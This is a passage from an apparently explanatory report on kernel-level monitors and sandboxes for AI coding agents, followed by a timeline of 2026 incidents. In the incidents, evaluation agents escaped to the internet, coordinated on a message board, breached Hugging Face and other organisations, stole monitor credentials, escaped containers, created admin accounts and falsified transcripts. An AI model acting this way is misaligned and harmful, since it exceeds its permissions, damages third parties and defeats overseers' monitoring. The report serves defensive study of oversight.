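The scoring exaggerates this difference. Qwen also judged the outcomes, and it was instructed to count a violation as handled if the agent learned of it and might try to comply, even if nothing further happened. A notice counted only if the agent could read it, so a rule that only notifies could not score once the explanations were removed. Their removal probably also explains why wrong interventions fell from 18 to 1, because compliant agents no longer received warnings that could discourage them.

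The figure of 86 is thus closer to the number of violations the agent was notified of than to the number ActPlane prevented. Zheng and colleagues reviewed the judgements the model flagged as doubtful, along with 50 chosen at random, and agreed with all of them. A repeat with a DeepSeek model gave similar overall results.

A more direct test of harm used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 tasks that ask an agent to do something unsafe, such as leak a credential or wipe a system's configuration. Without ActPlane, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 tasks. ActPlane ended the operation in 78 of those, or 74 per cent. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had turned out safe without it.

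A model that read only the task description wrote the rules for this test. The description often named the file or command involved, which helped considerably. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction is in a document the agent hasn't read yet, so a model writing rules beforehand wouldn't know about it.

### A contract for each task

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has a person decide what each task may access. It refuses operations using marks similar to those in Agent-Warden, which Cui and Gu also worked on.

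Somebody first lists the company's assets, meaning the files and folders that need protection. For every task, each asset gets one of three settings:

- `allow` adds no restriction;
- `deny` refuses access;
- `no_egress` lets the task use the file but cuts off the network for any process the file's data may have reached.

A model may suggest the settings, but a person has to confirm each one. A launcher then creates the task's first process and holds it before it can run any of the agent's code. A privileged service installs the contract in the kernel, attaches it to that process and reads it back to make sure it is there. The launcher lets the process continue only after this check, because an agent that started earlier could read a file before the rule protecting it was in place. If any step fails, the task doesn't start.

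A contract can allow Monday's cron job and block Tuesday's, even though the two system calls are identical. On Monday, the developer asks for nightly tests and sets /etc/crontab to `allow`. On Tuesday, the request concerns only the parser, so the developer sets it to `deny`, and the kernel refuses the agent's change. The kernel doesn't have to interpret either request, because the developer has already turned each one into a fixed rule for that session.

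The settings are coarse. Monday's agent could add any job to the crontab, including one nobody asked for. No setting permits reading but forbids writing, and most programs read something in /etc when they start, so the company couldn't deny access to the whole directory. The developer also has to think of the crontab in advance, because an asset missing from the list is unprotected.

### Following a secret from a file to the network

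To enforce `no_egress`, the kernel keeps a state S = ⟨L, E⟩ for each process and supported object, such as a file. L records which tasks have influenced it. E is 1 if it may not send data to the network and 0 otherwise. When information may have passed between two things, ContractWarden joins their states:

⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩.

Here ∨ means bitwise "or", so the joined state includes every task in either L, and its E is 1 if either original E was 1. A process takes on the state of a file it opens for reading, and a file takes on the state of a process that opens it for writing. Child processes inherit their parent's state.

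Suppose customers.csv has the setting `no_egress`. A script started by the coding agent copies part of it into summary.txt. Another program, which already has a connection open to an outside server, then reads the summary.

| Step | What the kernel does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The script opens customers.csv | Allows the read and restricts the script | E = 1 for the script |
| The script opens summary.txt for writing | Joins the script's state to the file's | E = 1 for summary.txt |
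| The other program reads summary.txt | Joins the file's state to the program's | E = 1 for the program |
| The program sends data to the server | Finds E = 1 and returns an error | Nothing leaves the machine |

ContractWarden checks both when a process opens a connection and when it sends data. A check only at opening would have missed this case, because the connection was already open before the program read anything restricted.

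Errico describes nearly the same sequence, a sensitive read followed by an outside transmission, and says the kernel can't connect the two events without help from the application. ContractWarden connects them for files that someone has declared sensitive, but it can't determine whether the company wanted a particular transmission.

It will also refuse many harmless ones. The rules track what a process could have passed on, without looking at the data, so the program couldn't even send a weather report after reading the summary. The rules make no exception for trusted destinations either. If the harness runs under the contract and reads the output of a command that opened customers.csv, the harness should become restricted too. It could then no longer reach a model hosted by an outside provider, which would effectively end the session. This is the right outcome for a company that wants to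 keep the data from the provider, but it would surprise a developer who had only asked for a row count.

### 570 passing runs

Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties, each 30 times, and ContractWarden passed all 570 runs. They judged most outcomes by whether the system call returned an error and whether any forbidden effect remained, which is better evidence than an entry in the monitor's own log. The properties covered the sequence above, restrictions passed through pipes, and tasks whose contracts failed to install.

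The repetitions guard against faults that appear only with unlucky timing, but they don't amount to 570 different situations. The researchers also chose the 19 properties to match their own design. ContractWarden's guarantee covers declared assets and the supported operations on them. It doesn't cover some of the ways processes can exchange data, files more than about 32 folders below a protected one, or a compromised kernel. Cui and colleagues also haven't tested whether people choose sensible settings, and a developer who approves 20 contracts a day may soon stop reading them.

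Cui and colleagues tested ActPlane once on each of the same properties. It passed 9, partly met 4 and failed 3, while 2 were unsupported and 1 worked differently. In one case, ActPlane refused the creation of a file but left an empty file behind. If it refused the coding agent's attempt under /etc in the same way, it would keep out the new setting but leave an empty file like the one MolTrust's agent tried to create with touch. The tests don't cover most of what ActPlane's rules about order can do, so these results aren't a general ranking.

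### Why the reported overheads differ so much

Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane increases running time by 1.9 to 8.4 per cent. Cui and colleagues measured increases of up to 179 per cent.

| Workload | Tested by | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed agent session | Zheng and colleagues | 1.9% | |
| Building the Linux kernel | Zheng and colleagues | 6.5% to 8.4% | |
| Repeated file access, virtual machine | Cui and colleagues | 33% to 61% | 12% to 13% |
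| Repeated file access, physical machine | Cui and colleagues | 137% to 179% | 36% to 62% |

These results are compatible, because the workloads differ in how much of their time goes on opening files:

overhead = number of operations × added time per operation ÷ normal running time.

Zheng and colleagues report that opening a file normally takes 0.58 microseconds, and 6.92 microseconds with 32 ActPlane rules loaded. For a program that only opened files, the overhead would be over 1,000 per cent, far more than Cui and colleagues found. But an agent that opened 100,000 files in a minute would lose 100,000 × 6.34 microseconds, or about 0.6 seconds, an overhead of roughly 1 per cent. This is close to the figure for the replayed session.

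In a separate test, a million cycles of opening, reading and closing a file took 765 milliseconds without ContractWarden and 1,020 with it. This is an overhead of 33 per cent, but it adds only about a quarter of a microsecond to each cycle.

Percentage slowdowns on the two machines are also hard to compare. In one file test, ContractWarden added about 1.8 seconds on the virtual machine and 0.5 seconds on the physical one, but the percentage was smaller on the virtual machine because the test normally took much longer there.

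Either system is probably fast enough for a coding agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. The difference would matter more on a build server. Zheng and colleagues measured ActPlane only while no rule was being broken, and Cui and colleagues left out the time a person spends approving the contract. If approval takes 30 seconds, that is longer than the total delay added to about a hundred million file accesses.

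### Trying the command on a copy first

ContractWarden has to decide about each operation as it happens. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) instead lets the whole command run first, on a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls with strace and holds its outgoing network requests. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the file changes to the real file system and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both, so the forbidden effects never reach the real machine even though the kernel doesn't refuse any operation.

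This suits the compiled program `./main`, whose behavior can't be predicted from its name. Tether would run it, detect its attempt to create a file under /etc, and discard the copy.

Tether also uses labels. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a sensitive inventory over the report and runs the same upload command. Tether refuses the second upload because copying the inventory gave the report the inventory's label.

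Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two coding-agent benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, the Claude Code feature in which a model reviews commands before they run.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless sessions blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
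| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Tether's false-positive rate was 2.3 per cent on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0 per cent on LinuxArena. Of its 74 false alarms, 50 concerned unrequested changes to protected files, such as an edit to /etc/passwd while installing a package. A company might well want to refuse some of those. Another 17 came from commands like a search of the entire disk, which opens every file, including the secret ones. Tether then treats the agent as having read the secrets and restricts what it does next.

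The perfect score applies only to sessions that Tether can follow. Sistla and colleagues excluded sessions with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block outright but can't trace in detail. They also excluded attacks that could be detected only by reading the content, such as a harmful change to code the agent was allowed to edit. These attacks made up 28 per cent of the remaining replayable sessions on one benchmark and 22 per cent on the other. Tether would be no better than ContractWarden at stopping a bad edit to the parser.

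The policy also had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the benchmarks. A language model drafted it, and they ran it on benchmark traces and changed rules that worked badly. They also set the permitted paths and hosts for each task from its description. A company with different tasks should expect some missed attacks and probably more false alarms.

Even the measured rate would be a burden. At the imaginary company with 10,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, Tether would stop about 465 harmless sessions along with the 10 harmful ones. Sistla and colleagues suggest asking the user in some of these cases, but that would partly bring back the problem of relying on users' approval.

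Tether can offer proof, which a language model can't. Its policies are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and the researchers proved, for example, that no sequence of permitted actions sends secret data to an outside host. The proof assumes that Tether correctly identifies what each command did. Testing found several gaps in that step, which the researchers fixed. Tracing with strace slowed the experiments considerably, and the researchers suggest replacing it with a faster method such as eBPF.

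### A sandbox with mostly fixed rules

A company might not need to track data. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that sets most of its restrictions before a command starts. It could limit the coding agent to reading the system's libraries, writing in the repository and a temporary folder, and connecting to two or three named servers. The agent's attempts to access /etc and the developer's SSH key would then fail, regardless of what it had read or why it made them.

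Sandlock uses two kernel features: Landlock, which lets an ordinary program limit which files it and its descendants can use, and seccomp, which filters their system calls. Neither requires administrator rights, but loading ActPlane or ContractWarden does. A developer could therefore install Sandlock as easily as Prempti, and it would still apply to the programs a command starts.

Some checks can't be made in advance, such as whether an address belongs to a permitted server. For these, the kernel holds the system call while a supervisor program decides whether to allow it. The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a session, for instance by removing network access after a package is installed. If Sandlock can't apply a rule reliably, it refuses the operation.

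Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the time a command takes to start. Docker, a common program for running containers, took 44 times as long as Sandlock in the same test. Startup time matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. A database ran at nearly its normal speed inside the sandbox, although network messages that needed the supervisor's approval took about 35 microseconds longer per round trip.

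The evidence that Sandlock confines programs is still limited. Wang and Zheng report that all ten of their checks, such as attempts to read a forbidden file and connect to a forbidden host, gave the expected result. They haven't measured how often the rules would interrupt an agent's ordinary work. They recommend a virtual machine for hostile programs, because Sandlock relies on the same kernel as everything else on the computer.

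Fixed rules can also separate secrets from the network. Sandlock can split a job into stages connected by a pipe, so that one stage reads customers.csv without network access and another contacts the server without access to the file. ContractWarden would restrict the second stage as soon as it read from the pipe. Sandlock lets the second stage read the data and keep its connection, so it can send a count of the rows, but the developer has to make sure the first stage passes on only data that may be sent to the server.

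Sandlock would probably be enough for the parser fix, since the agent needs little beyond the repository. It fits Monday's request less well, because somebody would have to grant access to /etc/crontab first. Enforcing the rule "run the tests before committing" requires a record of earlier events, which ActPlane adds.

None of the four systems, in their usual form, covers the colleague's unsanctioned agent. ContractWarden, Tether and Sandlock apply only to commands started through them, and ActPlane has to start the agent or recognise its program by name. Until somebody finds the agent and brings it under one of them, the company relies on file permissions to stop it and on a monitor such as Falco to report what it does.

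## How long unauthorised agent actions went unnoticed in 2026

A monitor can report a forbidden action within seconds, but somebody has to read the alert, work out which agent was responsible and stop the agent. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their own tests had broken into other organisations' computers. The two companies took between about a week and nearly four months to find out.

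An organisation may detect an intrusion before it knows who is responsible, and the public may hear about it much later. The table therefore lists each date separately.

| Case | Unauthorised action | First detection by anyone | Attribution to the agent | Containment | Notice to the affected party | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, exact date unknown | 20 July | At Hugging Face by 16 July, exact date unknown; at OpenAI from 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
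| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | Mid-August | Unknown | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April, exact dates unknown | 23 July, except for one harmful package (about an hour after upload, date unknown) | 23–24 July | Evaluations stopped on 23 July; end of clean-up unknown | 27 July, with one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 30 July |

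### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal package server. Some of their tasks were probably impossible, and many agents looked for a way to cheat. They reached the internet through the package server and found login tokens that users of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, had exposed online. They used these tokens to help break into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

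The agents had also set up a message board on the package server. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the messages with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the package server, responders discovered that they had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and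 resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, so missing records don't fully explain the delay. Responders had evidence that agents were breaking the rules but didn't treat it as a reason to stop them.

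The length of the delay also depends on when the count starts. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 July, when agents took over an outside application that they later used as a base. The table counts from 11 July, when they first entered Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI also found that agents in an unrelated test had used exposed Hugging Face tokens on 26 May to create a repository there.

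### Who connected the two investigations

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, and several signals together revealed the attack. It then used another model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Most of the attempted actions had failed, so a monitor that recorded only successes would have left out most of the evidence.

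The exact detection date is uncertain. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended when the agents' activity did, on 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday 11 July, which doesn't fit "earlier this week" very well. METR found that the attack wound down after many agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, so Hugging Face's response may not have been the only thing that ended it.

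On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating the alert, responders found an outside account where agents had stored Hugging Face credentials.

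When OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response to the intrusion. Its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Those matches connected the two investigations nine days after the intrusion began.

METR didn't check when OpenAI noticed, because OpenAI's investigation was outside METR's scope. However, Paganini (2026) relays a *Reuters* report with the same basic order of events, in which OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

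### From the alert to the first response

The alert on 19 July didn't stop the agents immediately. OpenAI's timeline gives these times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises an alert about unusual requests |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath their container |
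| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent completes its assigned evaluation task |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |

The response began five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and three minutes after an agent had finished its task. The stolen secrets included credentials for the security tool's own sensors. The agents had also escaped their container through a flaw in the Linux kernel. All the kernel monitors in the earlier sections depend on a sound kernel, and that machine no longer had one.

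Responders had to remove access as well as stop the runs, because ending an agent's run, like revoking a token, doesn't undo the access it has already created for others. They deleted the new administrator account about eight hours after the agent created it, and removed 22 such accounts in all. That day, a separate group of agents had also found a stored key left by the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

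### An email to a public inbox

The Medicare intrusion was much smaller but took longer to discover. OpenAI had asked an agent to find information about public spending on medicines. On 18 June, the agent got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The agent used no private account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account of OpenAI's email to the government.

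The Australian government's systems failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. The Hugging Face incident had prompted that review, so without the July alert the Medicare access might have gone unnoticed for longer.

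OpenAI told the government about the intrusion on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The access went undetected for about eight of those twelve weeks. OpenAI knew about it for the other four, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying it was "validating and investigating the facts" during that time. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

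The notice went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, told the national cyber security centre five days after the email. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. A faster monitor at OpenAI could have shortened the first eight weeks, but the rest of the delay came from how people handled information they already had.

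### Three months of unread evidence

Anthropic also reviewed its past tests because of the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

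The three incidents differed in how the models behaved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in each run that the system was real but didn't stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then took and used.
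- An internal test model broke into a company's application, partly with credentials it found exposed online. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. This was the fastest detection in any of these cases, but the systems detected only the harmful package, not the agent behind it or the intrusion at the security company. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, and it isn't known whether the third had.

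The earliest incidents date to April, so they went undetected for 84 to 113 days, depending on the exact date. Anthropic started reading the transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. In Opus 4.7's runs, the model's reasoning included the fact that it had reached a real system. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

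Such runs are rare, however, at six out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless runs would also raise about 141 false alarms.

### The connection and its remote effect

Suppose the company's coding agent asks an outside database to delete a table. A program on the agent's machine makes system calls to open a connection and send the encrypted request. The local kernel can record the address, the time and the amount of data. The database server then deletes the table, using system calls to its own kernel. A monitor on the agent's machine can't observe those calls, even if it loses no local events. It may record that a reply arrived, but if the reply is encrypted, the local system calls don't show whether the server deleted the table or rejected the request.

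An intermediary can make a connection look harmless. OpenAI's agents were supposed to contact the package server, which could pass their requests to the internet. On the agent's machine, such a request could look like permitted traffic to an internal address. In the Medicare case, the agent was supposed to look up public statistics. The request that broke the rules went through the portal's public reporting interface, so a list of approved addresses wouldn't distinguish it from an ordinary lookup.

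An investigator therefore needs records from both ends, and some detail that appears in both. At Hugging Face, the shared details were credentials, a server name and an outside account. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the package server, and Mukhija and Gupta warn that sharing credentials makes agents look identical in logs. So it was easier to find the company responsible than to work out which agent had taken each step.

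Agent transcripts can fill part of the gap because they include the remote service's responses, which let Anthropic find the intrusions without records from the affected organisations. But METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although each change was small. OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't alter the logs its monitors receive. Both statements could be true, because an intact log can still mislead if it contains a different command from the one that ran. A kernel record could help establish what ran, provided the agent hasn't taken control of the machine that produces it.

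OpenAI doesn't name the security tool that raised its alerts, so these incidents don't show whether Falco would have caught any of the intrusions.

### Monitoring added after the incidents

OpenAI says it is adding sensors on individual machines, a common standard for monitoring identities and networks, and tripwires that raise an alert if an agent touches them. It has also extended its monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning to training and evaluation runs, which it had monitored much less than internal coding work.

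OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags a problem. If responders can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after studying the incident and gives no false-positive rate. An earlier alert might not have stopped the agents sooner. On 27 June, responders understood that agents were misusing the package server but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI plans to set rules on which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and these rules address that decision more directly than an earlier alert would.

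In the same plan, OpenAI promises to settle who coordinates notices to affected parties. OpenAI published the plan on 26 August, when it already knew about the Medicare access, but did not email the Australian government until 15 days later.

After attackers spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. On 30 July, Anthropic announced plans to expand continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its testing partners more rigorously.

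### A login repaired in 31 seconds

Attackers also use agents. Help Net Security reports that Sysdig studied JADEPUFFER, a ransomware campaign in which an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds. Ransomware typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

At that speed, an agent could make about 58 such repairs in the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for notifying staff, and about 650 between the alert on 19 July and the first response. This comparison is rough because the speed is based on a single repair, and the whole attack may have gone faster or slower. The figure also comes from the announcement of Sysdig AI Defense.

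The Hugging Face attack is a better guide to how long defenders have. The agents went from running code on one worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Someone who received an alert within 30 minutes and acted on it could have had time to interrupt the attack. Defenders had less time to stop the package that Mythos 5 published, which ran on 15 systems in the hour before PyPI removed it.
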